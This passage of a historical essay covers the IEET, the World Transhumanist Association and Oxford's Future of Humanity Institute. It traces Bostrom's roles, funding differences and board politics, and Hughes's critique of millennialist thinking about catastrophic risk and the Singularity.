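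### Four programmes

In 2006 the institute also organised its work into four programmes. "Rights of the Person" aimed to broaden the concept of human rights. "Longer, Better Lives" argued for extending healthy life and opposed prejudice against the old and the disabled. "Envisioning the Future" collected images of posthumans and non-human intelligence from fiction and popular culture. "Securing the Future" looked for global solutions to threats to civilisation.

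In the same year, the WTA adopted three programmes that closely matched the institute's first three, and two of them had the same names. Only "Securing the Future" had no counterpart at the WTA.

Its clearest product was a seminar on global catastrophic risks, which the institute held with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation in Mountain View, California, on 14 November 2008. Hughes argued for stronger transnational government to reduce such risks. Treder thought the most disturbing talk may have been J. Storrs Hall's, about a "weather machine" that would use nanotechnology to control the Earth's climate.

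Hughes was optimistic that winter. In December Greely and six colleagues argued in *Nature* that mentally competent adults should be able to use drugs to improve their thinking, and called for research into the risks and policies to protect fairness and prevent coercion. Hughes called this the essence of technoprogressive policy and wrote, "Our ideas are increasingly the mainstream of biopolitical debate." The statement did match his position, and Greely had helped to organise the Stanford conference, but the signatories included leading neuroscientists and ethicists who could have reached the same view without the institute. Not all of the institute's readers shared Hughes's wider hopes. In a poll that month, only 29% of the 128 who voted thought the financial crisis would replace free-market ideas with social democracy worldwide.

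### The WTA's board in 2009

The alliance between left-wing and libertarian transhumanists broke down soon afterwards. Hughes later wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the WTA's board and pushed out the left. He named Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and a promoter of self-governing settlements at sea, as one of the allies they brought in. Hughes said money from the investor Peter Thiel then helped this side dominate the movement. He thought the financial crisis had made it harder for the two camps to set aside their economic differences.

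Hughes tells this from the losing side, and he gives no vote totals and quotes none of the people he blames. He also gets a related date slightly wrong, placing the association's change of name to Humanity+ in 2009, although the new name appeared in his own newsletter in December 2008.

"Takeover" may be too strong a word. The WTA's members had elected its board since 2002, and in 2006 Hughes expected to need their votes to stay on it. If the members chose the new board the same way, his opponents simply won an election. They could have won fairly, because the left was not a majority in his 2003 and 2005 surveys.

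A libertarian could also have seen the result as a correction. According to SourceWatch, Saletan had reported in 2006 that the association moved towards the centre-left under Hughes during a struggle between the two wings. The closest thing to a libertarian statement from those months is Bailey's spring 2009 paper, in which he accused Hughes of putting democratic decisions above the rights of minorities. But Bailey was writing about who should control enhancement, so his paper can't replace an account of the election by someone who won it.

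Hughes kept the institute, which had fellows instead of a voting membership.

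## What was Bostrom's part, and how did Oxford change it?

Bostrom moved to Oxford before he founded the institute, although short accounts of his career often suggest the reverse. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a lectureship at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and a British Academy fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty from 2003 to 2005. These dates match documents from the time. The WTA news that Yudkowsky relayed in May 2002 describes him as teaching at Yale, and the conference programme that Hughes posted on 11 April 2003 describes him as a research fellow at Oxford. He had therefore left Yale before the WTA held its conference there, and he had been at Oxford for more than eight months when 2004 began.

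Bostrom co-founded the institute from England, while Hughes ran it from Connecticut. It is easy to assume that Bostrom was also in Connecticut, because the two men met when both taught there, and the institute's registration and first address are there.

### Chair of the institute

In his lecture slides *(Trans)humanism & Biopolitics*, Hughes (2005) lists Bostrom as chair of both the WTA and the IEET, and himself as executive director of both. The slides include a survey from March 2005 and an invitation to a conference that July, so he probably wrote them between those dates, slightly before the institute's August 2005 news item about Bostrom's post. Hughes put both organisations under the heading "Contemporary Transhumanists", a label that some of the institute's fellows would have refused.

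Hughes handled the daily work, but it is less clear what Bostrom did as chair. His known contributions are writing and speaking. The institute's journal published his history of transhumanism, signed from Oxford, in April 2005, and he gave the closing keynote at the Stanford conference in 2006. In 2008 the journal reprinted his "Letter from Utopia", an imagined message from a posthuman future.

In his CV, Bostrom mentions co-founding the WTA and editing its journal in the early years, but he lists no post at the IEET. The institute's name appears only in the title of a 2009 book for which he lists an invited chapter. The publisher, Alphascript, was known for reprinting Wikipedia articles, so the entry is poor evidence that he worked for the institute. He also lists a $10,000 gift he obtained for the WTA in 2004, but none for the IEET.

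Bostrom's CV does not list him as chair, which suggests that the post took little of his time or that he later thought it too minor to include. The omission does not cast doubt on whether he was chair, because CVs are selective and this one is not always exact (it dates the WTA to 1997, a year too early).

The date Bostrom left is unknown. ProPublica's lists of the institute's officers begin with the 2020 tax return, which names George Dvorsky as chair and does not include Bostrom. The returns for 2021 to 2025 do not include him either. He could therefore have left at any time over about fifteen years. The returns for 2009, 2010 and 2011 should narrow the range, because charities name their officers on the longer IRS forms.

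### The Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and became its director. Its funding came mainly from James Martin, a computer consultant and author who also funded the university's new James Martin School for the 21st Century, to which FHI belonged. Bostrom's CV lists $1,632,000 from Martin that year and $300,000 from a private donor. The university set an initial term of three years.

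On its first web page, a placeholder until its official site was ready, the Future of Humanity Institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It listed four research programmes. One, on global catastrophic risks, was to examine which threats could end the human species, how probable they are, and whether anyone could reduce them at reasonable cost. Another was on radical future technologies such as molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence. The programmes also covered some unusual philosophical arguments, including the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer how long humanity will last from our place in the sequence of all humans who will ever live.

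The other two programmes were about human enhancement. FHI planned to study how science could improve thinking, mood and healthy lifespan, and whether people's judgements about such changes were justified or biased. Half of its opening agenda therefore overlapped with the IEET's main subject. FHI also promised to supply background missing from "contemporary bioethical and biopolitical discussions", the discussions Hughes spent his time on.

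Enhancement remained important at FHI for several years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes FHI's first major project as ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg, who had sat on the WTA's interim board and later joined FHI, admits that researchers sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. By 2010 this line of research was ending. FHI's members had concluded that enhancement would probably matter much less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence.

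Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. The two institutes thus began with much the same interests, and their subjects diverged mostly later.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, while the IEET, which had always had much less money, kept operating. According to FHI's farewell page, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The page attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds" but does not give the Faculty's reasons.

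### Salaries and politics

If Martin's grant covered FHI's first three years, it came to $544,000 a year, nearly twelve times the IEET's income in 2011. Even so, FHI considered itself short of money. Sandberg counts only three salaried researchers at FHI in its early years, besides the director. The IEET had an unpaid director and an assistant it shared with the WTA.

Salaries made a great difference to what FHI and the IEET could each produce. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. The IEET's fellows also wrote a good deal, but they earned their living elsewhere, and much of their writing was commentary.

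FHI had less freedom because it was part of a university. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and its researchers felt they had to write papers that ordinary philosophers would recognise as philosophy. The IEET could appoint an engineer, a futurist or a media critic without asking anyone, but it could not offer them a career. A fellowship from an organisation whose address was Hughes's office was also far less prestigious than a post at Oxford.

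The two institutes also worked in different ways. The IEET had a political position and looked for policies that would put it into practice. Its home page still says it is building "a global technoprogressive ideological current". In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom described an "opportunistic research agenda" that favoured questions where analysis could make progress and the answers would most help humanity. FHI did want to influence governments, and the James Martin School encouraged it to, but it had no official position on who should pay for enhancement or how much the state should regulate it. It was not neutral about enhancement itself, as is clear from the programme title "Maximizing human potential".

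### Did FHI grow out of the IEET?

Bostrom founded the IEET and FHI within about two years of each other, but the evidence does not support treating FHI as the IEET's academic successor. In his account of how FHI came about, Sandberg credits Martin and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford centre that shared offices with FHI until 2021, and does not mention the IEET. FHI's money came from other donors, and there is no sign that staff, funds or a research programme passed from one institute to the other.

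Bostrom's interest in the subject also predates both the IEET and FHI. His paper on existential risks appeared in 2002, when the WTA still published the journal. In 2004 he and the philosopher Julian Savulescu gave a graduate lecture series at Oxford called "Human Enhancement, Artificial Beings, and the Future of Humanity", a title that would also have described FHI's first programme well. He developed these ideas among transhumanists, and in that sense the movement contributed to FHI. But he could have founded FHI in much the same form if the IEET had never existed.

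Hughes did not claim FHI as an offshoot, though he had the most to gain from doing so. He later traced FHI's work on catastrophic risks to a programme that Bostrom created after becoming its director. The institutes did share people, several of whom contributed to the same book.

### Salvation, doom and the Singularity

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) brought together specialists on dangers from asteroids to nuclear war. Milan Cirkovic, an astronomer in Belgrade, dates the idea for the book to a stay in Oxford in 2004. Hughes wrote a chapter, Yudkowsky wrote two, and Mike Treder, an IEET fellow, co-wrote one on nanotechnology. All three had served on the WTA's board with Bostrom. Most of the other authors had no obvious connection with transhumanism.

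Hughes's chapter is about how people think about catastrophe, and he says he is not assessing how likely any particular disaster is. His subject is millennialism, the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and a perfect one will take its place. He finds it in Christianity, in Buddhist uprisings in China and in revolutionary Marxism, so it does not depend on belief in the supernatural. Some millennialists think people must build the new world themselves, while others think history will take its course whatever anyone does, and that believers can at most save a few souls before the end.

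Hughes then finds the same pattern in predictions about artificial intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a Singularity in 2045, after which people would merge with superintelligent machines. Hughes compares this with the Rapture, in which God carries the faithful to safety and leaves everyone else behind. The counterpart to damnation came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that humans who stayed on Earth too long might well be "eaten" by more advanced competitors. Kurzweil also insisted that wars and depressions had not slowed technological progress, a view Hughes likens to religious fatalism. Hughes also cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who predict such an event expect it within their own lifetimes.

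Hughes warns against four errors:

- excessive optimism;
- excessive pessimism;
- fatalism;
- messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world.

He thinks all four lead people to underrate collective political action. They can also make anyone who disagrees look like an enemy of humanity, which in extreme cases has ended in violence.

He does not want to get rid of apocalyptic feeling altogether, because it can push slow institutions to act. His best example is the "millennium bug", the fear that old software would fail on 1 January 2000 because it stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and the date passed quietly. He contrasts this with American spending on defence against bioterrorism after 2001, which he thinks drew attention away from more likely and more deadly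 threats such as pandemic influenza.

Hughes (2008) covered similar ground in *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*, a half-hour talk at the conference on catastrophic risks that FHI organised that year. Yudkowsky also spoke there.

Hughes later wrote that his chapter had treated Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute as holding the "messianic" version of the belief, because they hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from a hostile one. He called this a form of magical thinking. The printed chapter names neither Yudkowsky nor his institute, so Hughes may have been remembering a draft or the talk. He did not extend the criticism to Bostrom, and he credited the new interest in catastrophic risks with making many transhumanists take regulation and security policy seriously.

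A belief can look like religion and still be true, as Yudkowsky pointed out at the end of his chapter on cognitive biases, which comes directly after Hughes's. He argued that finding the odds of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy, and that calling the idea apocalyptic does not change them. In his view, critics who suspect a psychological error should first show what the other person has got wrong about the facts. Yudkowsky was not answering Hughes, but the objection applies to Hughes's argument, especially the later version. It is weaker against his chapter, where he concedes that great pessimism is sometimes justified, as it was during the Cuban missile crisis.

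Bostrom had also separated two ideas that Hughes treated as one. In his 2005 history, he distinguished a mystical version of the Singularity from a prediction that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. He traced the mystical version to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and said it had not caught on among transhumanists. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a still better machine, and so on. One can dispute each step of that argument without knowing anything about the psychology of the people who accept it.

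Hughes's complaint about politics is harder to dismiss, because a small group that learns how to build a safe machine cannot by itself make other developers build theirs the same way. Someone has to persuade or compel them, and Hughes was right that this is a job for governments. Yudkowsky answered in his chapter on AI that political strategies can work but usually need a movement and decades of effort, while a technical project needs only enough talent and money for a particular task. It makes sense to begin with the technical problem if dangerous AI might arrive sooner than a political movement could win. FHI later took up AI governance as well, and in 2018 published a research agenda on it by the political scientist Allan Dafoe.
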